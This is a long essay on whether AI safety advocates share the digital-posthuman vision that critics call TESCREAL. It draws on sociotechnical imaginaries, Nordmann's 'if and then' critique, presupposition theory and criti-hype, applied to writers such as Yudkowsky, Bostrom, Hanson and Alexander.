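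Much of this dispute depends on whether a person can survive as an upload. If everyone on Earth uploaded, no biological humans would remain. Nobody would have died if an upload with a woman's memories, personality and preferences is still that woman, but everybody would have if it is only a copy. Brennan accepts that Torres is entitled to the view that uploads are only copies but resents the "vitriol and condescension" that come with it. *Homo sapiens* would be gone in either case, so Torres can fairly call the outcome the extinction of our species, but someone who wants it is not necessarily indifferent to people's deaths. Brennan's point does not answer the charge of endorsement, because people who think they would survive uploading have more reason to want it.

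Brennan conceded a good deal to Torres, who describes the conflict as a family dispute. Many rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen, Brennan said, because "we have very similar views in a lot of ways", just as Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. But Brennan also described parties where about half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct, which is a serious disagreement, however much the guests may have in common.

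In an earlier essay, Brennan went further and wrote that the people Torres calls TESCREALists usually have a concrete vision of the future they want, with interstellar colonies and nonhuman minds that surpass their creators. Brennan acknowledged that many people find this vision unappealing, and that the discussion needs more people "who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16". This is a substantial concession from a defender to the claim that other futures get too little attention. Brennan complained that Torres rejects technological progress and offers only a vague alternative.

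Lazar objects that the framework leaves out some of the history. He also told Religion News Service that the framework has received little serious engagement because Gebru and Torres attack people who disagree with them on social media. Torres answered that the term is fairly new and its use is growing. In 2026 Torres also challenged Lazar to explain the origins of the ASI race without mentioning all seven ideologies, which Torres said was impossible.

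There is good evidence that these ideologies played a part in the race to build AGI. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. But even if a full history of the race has to include all seven ideologies, it may have to include other causes too. Torres traces the Silicon Valley worldview further back, to capitalism among other things, and Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds TESCREAL beliefs. If profit and rivalry between companies would have driven the race anyway, the ideologies explain less of it, and so do the warnings from people who held them.

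### What would count against the five claims?

A writer can condemn one digital future and want another. The best test of endorsement is therefore whether the writer would be content for humanity to stay biological forever, even if alignment were solved and uploading were safe and voluntary. A yes would be strong evidence against the charge that the writer shares the enthusiasts' vision. Yudkowsky's remarks about a great tragedy and beings of light come close to a no. Learning what AI safety advocates in general want would require asking many of them, including newer ones.

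The likelihood claim is easier to check when writers give probabilities, but critics have to say which event they mean. An ASI that killed everyone and spread through the galaxy might leave a universe inhabited by software minds, with no uploaded humans and no paradise. Someone who thought this outcome most likely would expect artificial successors but give Torres's utopia very little chance. Yudkowsky seems to hold roughly this view. In *Transcript* he said that even if OpenAI became as careful as he wanted, it would fail and "the world would be destroyed". Low odds on both uploaded humans and artificial successors would count against the likelihood claim, but low odds on utopia alone would not.

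One can test the claim about stakes by removing the digital future from a writer's argument and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Much of what Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their website would still hold if posthumans were impossible. For example, they object that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a cure that superintelligence might bring. They add that gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrowly focused AI could help patients without that danger.

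Torres attributes to longtermists the argument that the worst thing about an AI catastrophe is that trillions of future people, most of them digital, would never exist. That argument would not pass this test. A writer may hold both views, in which case it helps to know which they would choose if the two conflicted. In his answer to Faggella, Yudkowsky described an extreme conflict of this kind and chose the superintelligences.

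Exclusion is harder to judge from a single text, because no essay can discuss every possible future. Evidence against it would include safety advocates who take futures without software minds seriously, and organizations that keep working on present harms as they pay more attention to ASI. Brennan points out that large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between charities that mainly help people alive now and those that mainly help future people. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that these funders ignore the present, but it doesn't address Gebru and Torres's complaint about companies that talk about future catastrophes to avoid responsibility for what their products do today.

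The claim about effect is about what warnings cause, regardless of what the people who make them believe or want. It would be weaker if historians found that warnings had slowed AI development, or that the race would have gone much the same way without them. Verdon makes a version of this claim. He told Hsu that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely, and compared them to researchers who study how viruses could become more dangerous and end up creating one that leaks from a lab. He wants people to stop dwelling on doom and build AI that improves their lives, while Gebru and Torres want developers to give up on AGI and build systems with defined uses. Verdon may be wrong about doom, and Gebru and Torres about safety talk, but a writer's hatred of the future he warns about is not evidence against either view.

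## Can a feared future be a sociotechnical imaginary?

Gleiberman wrote that talk of catastrophe had helped put a transhumanist "sociotechnical imaginary" on research and policy agendas. The term comes from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and society shape each other. STS scholars usually define an imaginary as a vision of a desirable future, so the word seems odd for a world that Alexander and Bostrom feared.

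### From nuclear power to "desirable futures"

The STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff developed the concept with Sang-Hyun Kim. They first used it in a plan to compare science policy in the United States, South Korea and Germany. The plan won a US government grant in September 2007, as Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society records in *NSF Summary and Proposal*. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling's plan, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, defined imaginaries as "imagined forms of social life and social order" that centre on innovative science. This wording allows for feared futures, since people can imagine a form of social life that they would hate.

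Jasanoff and Kim introduced the idea in *Containing the Atom* (2009), which compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and so needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant vision was "atoms for development". The state imported nuclear technology and built it into its plans for the nation. In 1972 President Park Chung Hee, who was extending his own rule, issued a constitution with a new article calling for economic development and for science and technology to serve it.

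The contrast also appears in the two countries' laws on nuclear accidents. As of 1975, South Korea limited liability for an accident to 3 billion won, about 6.2 million dollars. The government had raised the limit to 50 billion won by 2001, but the American total was 10 billion dollars. The US Department of Energy also planned "permanent markers" at a military nuclear waste site in New Mexico to stop people in the distant future from digging into the waste by accident. Jasanoff and Kim argue that the two visions help explain why the countries responded so differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement.

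Fear therefore helped organize one of the concept's two founding cases. But the American government offered its citizens a vision of a country that could live with nuclear power because the state kept the danger under control, not a vision of meltdown. President Eisenhower had already tried to give the atom a more hopeful image in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, when, according to Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, the dreadful effects of radiation in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were becoming apparent.

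Jasanoff and Kim also thought that a fear could shape people's view of a technology even if nobody mentioned it. Two earlier researchers had found that the media seldom used the mushroom cloud over a ten-year period that included Three Mile Island. Jasanoff and Kim called this finding misleading. Their Google image search had returned about 40,800 mushroom clouds, and they thought people could subconsciously connect the bomb with nuclear power. Critics of AI safety reason in a similar way when they look for assumptions that a writer never states. But the search result is weak evidence of a subconscious connection, because it shows only that the picture is common, not what people think of when they look at a power station.

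Jasanoff revised the definition in the opening chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which she edited with Kim. She calls imaginaries "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (p. 4, quoted in Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, *Shaping the future*). People who hold such a vision share an understanding of how society should work. They think advances in science and technology can create that society, and that it will support further advances. Jasanoff also extended the concept from nations to companies, social movements and professional societies, so a community as small as the rationalists could have an imaginary.

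Jasanoff chose the word "desirable" deliberately. Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff* explains that she believed people work towards new technological futures because they have "positive visions of social progress". Fears accompany these visions, but hope comes first. Delaunay (2026), in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Health and Biomedicine*, still defines imaginaries as visions of desirable futures.

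### Resistance against the undesirable

Jasanoff did not keep strictly to this definition. On page 19 of the same chapter, she writes of visions of desirable futures "(or of resistance against the undesirable)", a line quoted in CASTAC's *Anthropology, STS, and the Politics of Imagination in Navigating Socio-Environmental Change* (2024).

The words in brackets seem to include opponents of em worlds, but Jasanoff wrote of visions *of resistance*. Such a group shares a picture of itself keeping out something it does not hope for. *Dreamscapes of Modernity* has a chapter about Austria called "Keeping Technologies Out". Another chapter covers global health security and the "pathogenic imaginary", and health officials clearly prepare for pandemics without wanting them.

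Jasanoff's Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard has also applied the term to opponents. Its reading list *Imaginations of Resistance* includes Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that started the American environmental movement. Carson described industrialization as destroying living things when many people saw it as progress. The list calls her account an imaginary and credits it with holding a varied movement together for nearly fifty years. This fits the wording on page 19, because environmentalists shared a cause as well as a fear.

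But in *Methodological Pointers*, a guide from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, the term also covers the disaster itself. The guide says films such as *Godzilla* helped define the postwar "imaginaries of nuclear and biological catastrophe". Critics of AI safety could cite this as a precedent for calling a feared future an imaginary, but it would not help them much. If *Godzilla* contributed to an imaginary, then people can share one without wanting the future it depicts, and sharing one no longer shows that AI safety advocates and AI enthusiasts have a common goal.

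### Two studies of AI

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compared three groups that disagree about the risks of AI, using one manifesto-like text for each: *The Problem* by Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future the writers pictured, whose interests and values they put first, what role they gave science, and how much power they thought people had to change course.

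The three futures are very different. MIRI's writers expect ASI to wipe out humanity unless governments agree on an "off switch", a way to halt its development. Andreessen expects markets and technology to bring abundance. DAIR's writers want research that serves marginalized communities, who would be free to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev nevertheless found determinism in all three texts, because each presents an outcome as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

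This is a very broad notion of determinism. A doctor who warns that an infection will kill an untreated patient is not a fatalist, and MIRI's writers would have little reason to ask for an off switch if they thought nothing could stop ASI. The finding is more useful as a description of how the groups argue. All of them, including the critics' own side, say the future depends on a drastic change of course now.

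The two researchers also quote Jasanoff's 2015 definition in full and then count MIRI's vision of extinction as an imaginary, without explaining how extinction could be desirable. They could have used her phrase about resistance to solve this problem, since MIRI's writers propose a way to keep ASI from being built. According to them, MIRI also accepts that AI could be a powerful force for good if its developers aligned it, a hope that fits the definition much better than extinction does.

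In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Barkett studied two essays from the autumn of 2024 by people who are building advanced AI. They are *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Altman's is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand, but Barkett found the same four moves in both. Both men present themselves as more sober than the people who hype AI, then make enormous predictions. They also describe AGI as the next stage of human history, admit risks but quickly return to the benefits, and describe a future that nobody could reach without companies like theirs.

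Altman, for example, says the story will not be entirely positive, and in the same sentence calls the upside "so tremendous" that we owe it to ourselves to work out how to handle the risks. This resembles what Gleiberman calls inoculation, where promoters admit a project's flaws to protect it. But Barkett's evidence is about executives who want to build the technology, and both essays were meant to describe its benefits, so it does not show that people who want to stop ASI are doing the same thing.

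The two essays show what Altman and Amodei were trying to do, but not whether they persuaded their readers, so Barkett calls the result an "imaginary-in-formation".

Amodei also wrote that he wanted to avoid the "sci-fi baggage" of futures with "uploaded minds, space exploration, or general cyberpunk vibes". Barkett thinks he objected only to how such futures are presented, because Amodei went on to predict that AI could cure most diseases and double the human lifespan. Those predictions are radical, but people who live twice as long are still biological, so the essay is poor evidence that Anthropic's leader was promoting digital posthumanity.

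Both papers also use the concept loosely. Oldenburg and Papyshev call imaginaries "rhetorical frames", but Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society says in *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* that they are more than discourse and often accompany the use of state power. Barkett attributes the 2015 definition, including the word "desirable", to the 2009 paper. Hendriks and colleagues, who reviewed 306 articles that use the concept, warn that repeatedly reapplying it may cut it off from the theory behind it.

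### Three futures and five conditions

The 2015 definition has five conditions. A group must hold the vision in common, institutions must stabilize it, people must perform it in public, technology must be able to deliver it, and the group must find it desirable. The table applies these conditions to the competitive em world, to a benign digital posthumanity in which software minds flourish, and to ASI in general.

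| Condition | Competitive em world | Benign digital posthumanity | ASI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held in common | No | By many of the AI safety field's founders | As an expectation, by rival groups |
| Stabilized by institutions | No good evidence | Weakly | Partly |
| Performed in public | By Hanson, mainly in print | By a few well-known writers | Yes |
| Attainable through technology | Yes, to Hanson and most of his opponents | Yes, to its supporters | Yes, to builders and opponents |
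| Desirable | To Hanson, on balance | Yes, to its supporters | To its builders; to Yudkowsky only if aligned |

People can know a future well without holding it in common. CASTAC describes a meeting in Ho Chi Minh City in late 2010, where Dutch consultants presented four possible futures for the Mekong Delta. The Vietnamese experts and officials knew all four but built the whole plan around one, a future of industrial farming that their government was widely thought to prefer. Similarly, Hanson's opponents Alexander and Caplan knew the em economy in detail but did not expect it.

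A benign digital posthumanity has more support. By Yudkowsky's account, nearly all of his field's founders hoped for one, though some people who worry about AI reject transhumanism. In *The voyages of concepts*, Carrigan (2021) asks how a communal vision differs from agreement among many individuals who have influenced one another. He suspects that "we call it communal because it has spread", in which case the word describes the agreement but does not explain it. Critics who say that safety advocates share a vision need to answer this question. Membership in the same online communities shows that people could have influenced one another, but not that they adopted a common goal.

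Institutional support is the hardest condition for the two digital futures to meet. CASTAC's example of a successful imaginary is the Dutch belief that engineers can keep the sea out, which the Netherlands has turned into dikes, sluice gates and storm barriers. The land behind these defences is sinking, partly because of them, so keeping people dry takes ever greater effort. The competitive em world has a book, some reviews and Hanson's proposal for subsidies. Some writers at established organizations hope for benign digital posthumanity, including Yudkowsky at MIRI, but MIRI now campaigns against building the ASI that he expects that future to require.

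The STS scholar Stephen Hilgartner has a better term for this kind of future, "vanguard vision", which means a future that a small elite promotes before a wider public has taken it up. Such visions can fail even with official help. Hendriks and colleagues describe a study of technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air in Sweden, which technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed but which had little resonance in society at large. Hilgartner's term fits benign digital posthumanity well, but it fits the em economy less well because few people besides Hanson were promoting it.

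ASI is a stronger case, because governments have begun to act on the prospect of very powerful AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev point to Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies catastrophic risks along with present harms, and to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which tied some rules to a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. But neither is specifically about ASI, and Oldenburg and Papyshev admit they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. American policy also shifted in 2025, when the Trump administration issued an order that treated AI as a race for global leadership and regulation as a possible obstacle.

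Public performance depends on who is speaking. Barkett argues that a prediction from the head of an AI company carries weight that the same prediction from an anonymous blogger would not. By this standard, Altman and Amodei have performed a vision of advanced AI more effectively than anyone has performed either digital future. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* and Yudkowsky's interviews are also public, but neither man runs a company that could build what he describes.

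Attainability is the only condition on which Hanson and most of his opponents clearly agree. It is also the weakest evidence of what a person wants. Most people think that a nuclear war is attainable through technology, but that doesn't mean they want one.

They disagree about whether these futures are desirable. Hanson preferred an em civilization to a future without AI, whereas Alexander was horrified. MIRI and Andreessen disagree just as sharply about building ASI now, although Yudkowsky would welcome an aligned one. The 2015 definition requires the future to be desirable, so the competitive em world is not an imaginary that its opponents share. The builders' version of ASI comes closest to meeting all five conditions, but even Barkett does not claim that it meets them all.

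### What an opponent can share

An opponent of one technology can still share a larger vision with its promoters, and *Containing the Atom* gives an example. In the 1990s an international project planned to supply North Korea with reactors of a South Korean design. South Koreans generally welcomed the plan because they expected it to ease tension with the North and relieve hardship there. Even many activists who opposed nuclear power, or sympathized with its opponents, supported it. They shared a hope for their country that reactors might help fulfil. But we know this from their support for the project, and could not have learned it from their objections to nuclear power at home.

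Other opponents do not share the vision at all, even though they have to live with its results. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* studies Buan, a rural town in South Korea where residents argued between 2003 and 2005 over a proposed nuclear waste storage site. National visions of the good society shaped the decision, while the residents' visions remained marginal. Residents who fought the site did not share the government's imaginary just because they spent two years talking about nuclear waste.

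Opponents can also change a vision from inside. *Imaginations of Resistance* includes Steven Epstein's study of AIDS activists, who learned the researchers' categories and used them to redirect medical research towards the activists' goals. Alexander is a little like these activists, because he argued with Hanson on Hanson's terms and proposed another powerful technology as the remedy.

The kind of resistance therefore matters. American regulators wanted to contain nuclear power so that the country could keep using it, while Austria's vision was to keep technologies out. Yudkowsky is closer to the American regulators, because he wants governments to halt ASI now but would call it a tragedy if nobody ever built it. Critics can show from his own words that he shares the enthusiasts' hope that it will eventually be built. Someone who wants humanity to do without ASI permanently is closer to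 the Austrian case, and shares with the enthusiasts only the belief that it could be built.

If critics mean no more than that belief, "horizon" is a more accurate word than "imaginary". Of their five claims, endorsement fits the standard definition of an imaginary most closely, because the definition requires people to want the future in question. Critics can drop this requirement and say that enthusiasts and opponents share an imaginary because both take digital minds seriously, but they cannot then use the word as evidence that the opponents secretly want what the enthusiasts want. They would need evidence of the opponents' hopes, and *Methodological Pointers* recommends interviews and observation for finding commitments that people do not write down. Alexander's published work is enough to show that he hoped for a benevolent superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think that he hoped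 for Hanson's ems.

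## Does arguing against a future concede that it is coming?

People can dread a future and still talk as though it were on its way. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complained that both supporters and opponents of human enhancement, the use of technology to give people far longer lives, sharper minds or new senses, talked this way. His main subject was nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, and he was writing long before Torres and Gebru coined TESCREAL. But his paper is the clearest early version of what critics now say about people who condemn em worlds.

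### How an "if" disappears

Nordmann's "if and then" starts with the unobjectionable claim that if a certain technology became possible, a moral problem would follow. Other people take up the problem because it is interesting, and soon they are discussing it without the condition. A technology that was only a possibility then seems like something everyone must prepare for.

In one of his examples, Nordmann says that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality from people amounted to murder. He calls this conditional "true and perfectly legitimate". He then gives the version that people slide into, in which anyone who doubts that research can bring about immortality within some relevant period is complicit in murder. This turns a question about a treatment that people already have into an accusation about one that may never exist. Anyone who accepts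 the accusation must support the research however small its chance of success, and even a scientist who expects the research to fail looks like an accomplice.

Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional". He thought opponents of enhancement made it easier by accepting the burden of proof. In his view, promoters should show that a technology is likely before anyone has to explain why it would be bad, and opponents who write long arguments against it free them from having to do so. He therefore called such debates "future friendly", even when some participants reject the future "with moral outrage". A critic of AI safety could make the same objection to Alexander's attack on Hanson.

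Nordmann also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in 2006 that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and he concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann compared this to creationists who want equal standing for their doctrine because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely. The comparison is harsh, because biologists have overwhelming evidence for evolution, while nobody in 2006 had comparable evidence that human-level AI was more than fifty years away. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible", a word few people would use now that AI has progressed so far. He was right that a possibility needs evidence before it deserves much attention, but his own sense of what was credible was not evidence.

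He did not object to imagination. Philosophers have long asked whether we might be brains in vats, and they learn from the idea without taking it "seriously enough to believe" it. Alexander does something similar in part of his review, where he uses a world of contented workaholics to ask whether he may defend his own values just because they are his. That question is worth asking whether or not one expects ems to exist. His claim that employers would drug their ems is different, because he offers it as a correction to Hanson's forecast.

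### The Netherlands under water

In a footnote, Nordmann gives an example of a sound conditional about the future: if global warming continues on its current course, the sea will cover the Netherlands within a few decades. He was interested in how people respond to such a sentence, and was not making a forecast. People asked whether they had reason to think the warming would continue and whether they could stop it, rather than working out an ethics for life under water. Their questions were about the present and the past, for which there is evidence. His example suggests testing a conditional by whether it leads people to check its "if" or lets them skip it.

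He found people skipping it in the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain implants. Totally paralysed patients with implanted electrodes had learned to spell out words on a screen by concentrating. In 2002 they could send 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might let patients communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020.

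The answer depends on what "similar" means. If the speed rose by 9.5 bits a minute every year, patients would reach 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters a minute. If it multiplied by 20 every four years, they would reach 2,000 letters a minute by 2014, more than twice the speed of normal speech. Nordmann doubted that there was any trend to continue, because spelling by concentration is not a slow version of transmitting thoughts. The minutes contained no good reason to expect the much faster implants that engineers have built since then.

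Alexander's review does well on the Netherlands test. He disputed Hanson's reasons for expecting ems before human-level AI, which bears directly on whether the "if" is true. Bostrom's passage on em workers does worse, because he supposes that conscious ems exist and immediately discusses their moods. But he had examined that supposition in a 2008 technical report with Sandberg on what it would take to emulate a brain.

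Both men also asked whether people could prevent the outcome. Bostrom's answer was a singleton, and Alexander's was a superintelligence with human values. Nordmann would hardly have been satisfied with Alexander's answer, which counters one speculative technology with another.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to respond as people did to the warning about the Netherlands, by making sure the condition is never met. The title is therefore a poor example of foreshortening, even if the claim that everyone would die is speculative.

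### What survives a denial

Nordmann explained that people drop the "if", but not how they can then convey that something is coming without claiming it. Philosophers of language explain this with presupposition, which is whatever a speaker takes for granted in order to say something else. Rumfitt's *Presupposition* (1998) gives the example "Kepler died in misery", which takes for granted that Kepler existed. On the view associated with the philosopher P. F. Strawson, the sentence would be neither true nor false if Kepler had never existed.

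In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker focuses more on speakers than on sentences. On his account, speakers presuppose whatever they treat as background shared by everyone in the conversation, even if they only act as though they believe it. Caplan, for example, acted as if ems were feasible through much of his debate with Hanson, but he thought an age of em was astronomically unlikely.

Linguists often test for presuppositions by denying a sentence and checking which assumptions remain. Potts, in a handout for a Stanford linguistics course, uses the example "Sam quit smoking." Someone who replies "No, he didn't" or "I doubt it" still takes for granted that Sam used to smoke. Hopes can leave an assumption in place too. In *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, the philosopher Stephen Yablo points out that if you hope you don't have to pick up your guru, you are not thereby hoping that you have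 a guru, or that you don't.

Someone who disagrees with the sentence "The coming em economy will be cruel" can answer that it won't be cruel, or that nobody knows whether it will. Both answers concede that an em economy is coming, because they dispute only the word "cruel". Someone who hopes that it will be kind concedes this too.

Someone can agree that "if ems became cheap, wages would fall" without saying whether ems will become cheap. The same is true of someone who answers that wages would hold up because governments would restrict copying. At most, both treat cheap ems as a possibility worth thinking about.

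The word "if" can also remove an assumption that a phrase would otherwise carry. Someone who says "If ems arrive, the em economy will be cruel" has not assumed that ems will arrive, because the first half of the sentence makes their arrival a condition. People who foreshorten a conditional drop that half and bring the assumption back, so Nordmann's complaint is about more than careless style. Hanson's subtitle, *Work, Love, and Life When Robots Rule the Earth*, has "when" where a more cautious writer might have put "if". A reviewer who argues only that life under the robots would be miserable does not challenge the assumption that robots will rule.

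Listeners often accept such assumptions. If a speaker says something that makes sense only on a certain assumption, and nobody objects, the conversation continues as if everyone had already agreed to it. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation. According to *Pragmatic Accommodation*, psychological experiments in a tradition Elizabeth Loftus began suggest that people accept assumptions this way almost automatically, even false ones, and that doing so can change their beliefs in the long term.

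In an experiment Loftus published in 1975, people watched a film of a car accident and then answered questions about it. Some had to say how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, although the film contained no barn. A week later, about 17 percent of them said they had seen one, compared with about 3 percent of the others. A phrase like "the coming em economy" could similarly lead readers to believe that such an economy is coming. But people have little reason to question a barn, whereas readers of a book about ems usually know the idea is disputed. Even in Loftus's experiment, most people asked about the barn did not report seeing it.

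To reject an assumption, a listener usually has to interrupt. Potts gives the example "Hey, wait a minute: I didn't know that Sam smoked!" The philosopher Rae Langton calls this blocking. The listener says the assumption out loud, so that it can no longer pass unnoticed. Caplan did this when he objected to Hanson's calling ems his readers' "descendants", instead of arguing about how well or badly the ems would live.

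### Five lines from Bostrom and Alexander

The denial test sorts some of the opponents' own lines as follows.

| Line | What someone who denies it still accepts |
|---|---|
| Alexander calls Hanson's book "probably wrong" | That Hanson wrote a book |
| Bostrom says that an em economy of joyful workers "could be quite paradisiacal" | Nothing about whether ems will come, since he has asked readers to suppose them |
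| Bostrom says in 2006 that a forecast for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption" | Nothing about whether such AI will come, since that is what the denial disputes |
| Alexander expects employers to suppress ems' sex drive about ten minutes into the age of em | Out of context, that there will be an age of em; in his review, only Hanson's supposition |
| Bostrom counts "having failed to create something better" as a cost of a bad outcome | That people could create something better than present humanity |

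Alexander's remark about the first ten minutes is the only line here that seems to take the arrival of ems for granted, and it does so only when taken out of a review that disputes their arrival. By writing "probably wrong", he tells readers not to accept the scenario in which he discusses wages and drugs. Someone who writes only that the em economy will be hell leaves its arrival unchallenged, so the record of opposition is stronger evidence where it contains doubts as well as horror.

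Bostrom's line about 2050 openly makes a claim about likelihood, so readers can dispute it directly, as Nordmann did. The line about creating "something better" is more useful to the critics, because a reader could deny that this failure would be a great loss and still accept that there is something better to create. To reject that assumption, the reader would have to ask what "better" means and for whom. But the assumption is about value, not about which future is coming, so it supports the critics' claim about what Bostrom thinks is at stake much better than their claim about what he expects.

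Five lines are far too few to establish how either man usually wrote. The test also measures only wording, not belief. A writer who firmly believes that ems are coming can still put "if" in front of every sentence, and a careless writer who thinks the idea absurd can leave it out.

### Unlikely disasters

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008, using cost-benefit reasoning to argue that even a very unlikely disaster can merit attention and preparation if it would be bad enough. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, lists her among the scholars who think ethicists should consider possible futures as well as current technology.

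Home insurance works on this principle. Suppose a house would cost 300,000 dollars to rebuild and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is 300 dollars. An owner who couldn't afford to rebuild might sensibly pay 400 dollars for cover, even though 999 owners in 1,000 will get nothing back. Buying the insurance doesn't mean the owner expects a fire. Similarly, Alexander could worry about a competitive em world and bet against it without contradicting himself.

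But suppose the owner's neighbours talk about fires so often that the owner comes to believe the chance is 1 in 50. The expected loss now seems to be 6,000 dollars, and the owner may pay twenty times what the risk justifies. The owner has calculated correctly from a wrong probability. Nordmann had complained that speculation causes this kind of error by making remote possibilities look more likely than anyone has reason to think.

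Roache mentions this complaint but expressly sets it aside, because she does not think it makes a compelling case against speculation by itself. That is fair, since the best remedy for inflated odds is a better estimate, not silence. But the complaint is the part of Nordmann's argument that matters most for the dispute over ems. Defenders can use Roache's reply to show that warning about an unlikely future is reasonable, but not that their warnings leave readers with an accurate idea of how unlikely it is.

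Two years after his original paper, Nordmann described how ethicists might make a future seem more likely without making any false claims. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) argue that researchers who discuss the ethics of nanotechnology lend more credibility to its power and promise. They add that its most visionary promoters are the first to ask for such discussion. Even a conditional sentence can add credibility, because readers may reason that serious people would not spend years on a fantasy. The denial test cannot detect this added credibility. Nordmann and Rip do not measure it, so their claim remains a plausible guess about readers.

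They also reply to the argument from severity. The editors of a book on nanoethics had written that advanced nanotechnology would be so disruptive that it merited consideration even if it was a remote possibility. Nordmann and Rip answer that attention is limited, so discussing a remote possibility takes attention away from other issues. They point to medicine, where ethicists had worried about tests that would find diseases nobody could treat. But extra data about a patient are of little use until researchers establish a causal link with disease, so the first question was whether the tests would diagnose anything.

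Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) quotes a recent form of the argument from severity, which holds that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, however many credible models point the other way. The calculation is correct if the 1 percent figure is. But nobody can look up the chance of an em economy the way an insurer looks up the chance of a fire. A writer who picks 1 percent because it sounds modest may be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the expected stakes would then be wrong by the same factor.

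Asteroid surveys could satisfy both Roache and Nordmann. In 1908 an object from space exploded over the Tunguska River in Russia with the force of 5 to 30 megatons, and it could easily have killed millions of people had it hit an inhabited area. Such impacts are rare, but Practical Ethics' *Duck and cover* (2008) reports that NASA and other agencies had reduced the danger by about 90 percent within a few years, at low cost, by surveying the sky. Astronomers worked out where the large asteroids were going, without deflecting any, so they were responding to an unlikely disaster by checking the "if". Ems can't be surveyed in this way, but researchers can study how much of a brain a computer model must reproduce and whether engineers are getting any closer.

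### Exploration without prediction

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, takes a middle position. He accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, but only after people have identified which parts of a scenario follow from established science, which are guesses, and which are there for the sake of argument. He calls reflection on speculative ideas explorative philosophy and thinks it can never count as applied ethics, which advises people on decisions they actually face. People can use it to understand how they think about human beings and what they assume about the future, but not to decide what a government should do about a machine that may never exist.

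By this standard, Bostrom's discussion of what mood would make ems most productive is good explorative philosophy, because he states his assumptions and admits that he does not know the answer. Hanson's proposal to subsidize technologies that would bring the em era sooner is a policy recommendation, so it needs much stronger evidence, as would a demand for a law against copying ems.

A difficulty for Grunwald is that the right time to act may come before the evidence does. De Jong describes a choice between acting too early and acting too late. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know where it will lead. By the time they know, companies and governments may depend on it. Large quantum computers, for example, might break the codes that protect today's communications, and de Jong does not think designers could fully remove this danger by making the machines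 adaptable, so someone has to think about it in advance.

De Jong proposes matching the questions to the maturity of the technology. Early on, ethicists should mainly ask who is promoting a vision, what they assume and why it appeals to them. Detailed questions about consequences become more useful as the uncertainty shrinks. Brey, writing in 2012, also worried that ethicists would get lost in idle speculation based on mistaken projections. Ems are at an early stage, so on de Jong's scheme Taillandier's question about how transhumanists imagine the posthuman is better timed than Hanson's estimate of an em's wages. But de Jong, like Roache, also allows that even an unlikely scenario may deserve serious attention if its impact would be vast.

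### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, explains it as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype about the technology it attacks. Such critics accept what promoters say a technology can do, but call the result terrible instead of wonderful. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, connected the idea with predictions of AI doom, joking that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

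Sharma's own subject is AI that cannot do what its makers claim, such as software that is supposed to read people's emotions. Senator Jeff Merkley warned that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Sharma objects that this fear might lead to a ban on using the software at protests while leaving employers free to use it on job applicants. The fear would also support the makers' claim that the software works. Sharma thinks critics should focus on its failure to work and on the people it already harms.

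Alexander fits this pattern only in part. He accepted the technology in Hanson's forecast and was horrified where Hanson was calm, but he rejected much of the rest. He also wasn't repeating a sales pitch, since nobody has an em to sell, whereas Merkley was discussing a product that companies already sell and researchers can test.

Bostrom fits it even less well, because he developed much of the frightening scenario himself. His essay on how evolution might eliminate joy and art appeared in 2004, twelve years before *The Age of Em*. Hanson had been writing about the economics of uploaded minds since the 1990s, so Bostrom was not working in isolation. But he reached his conclusion through his own argument about competition, rather than just recasting a promoter's promise as a threat. The same is true of Alexander's ascended economy, which he drew from Land and which contains no ems.

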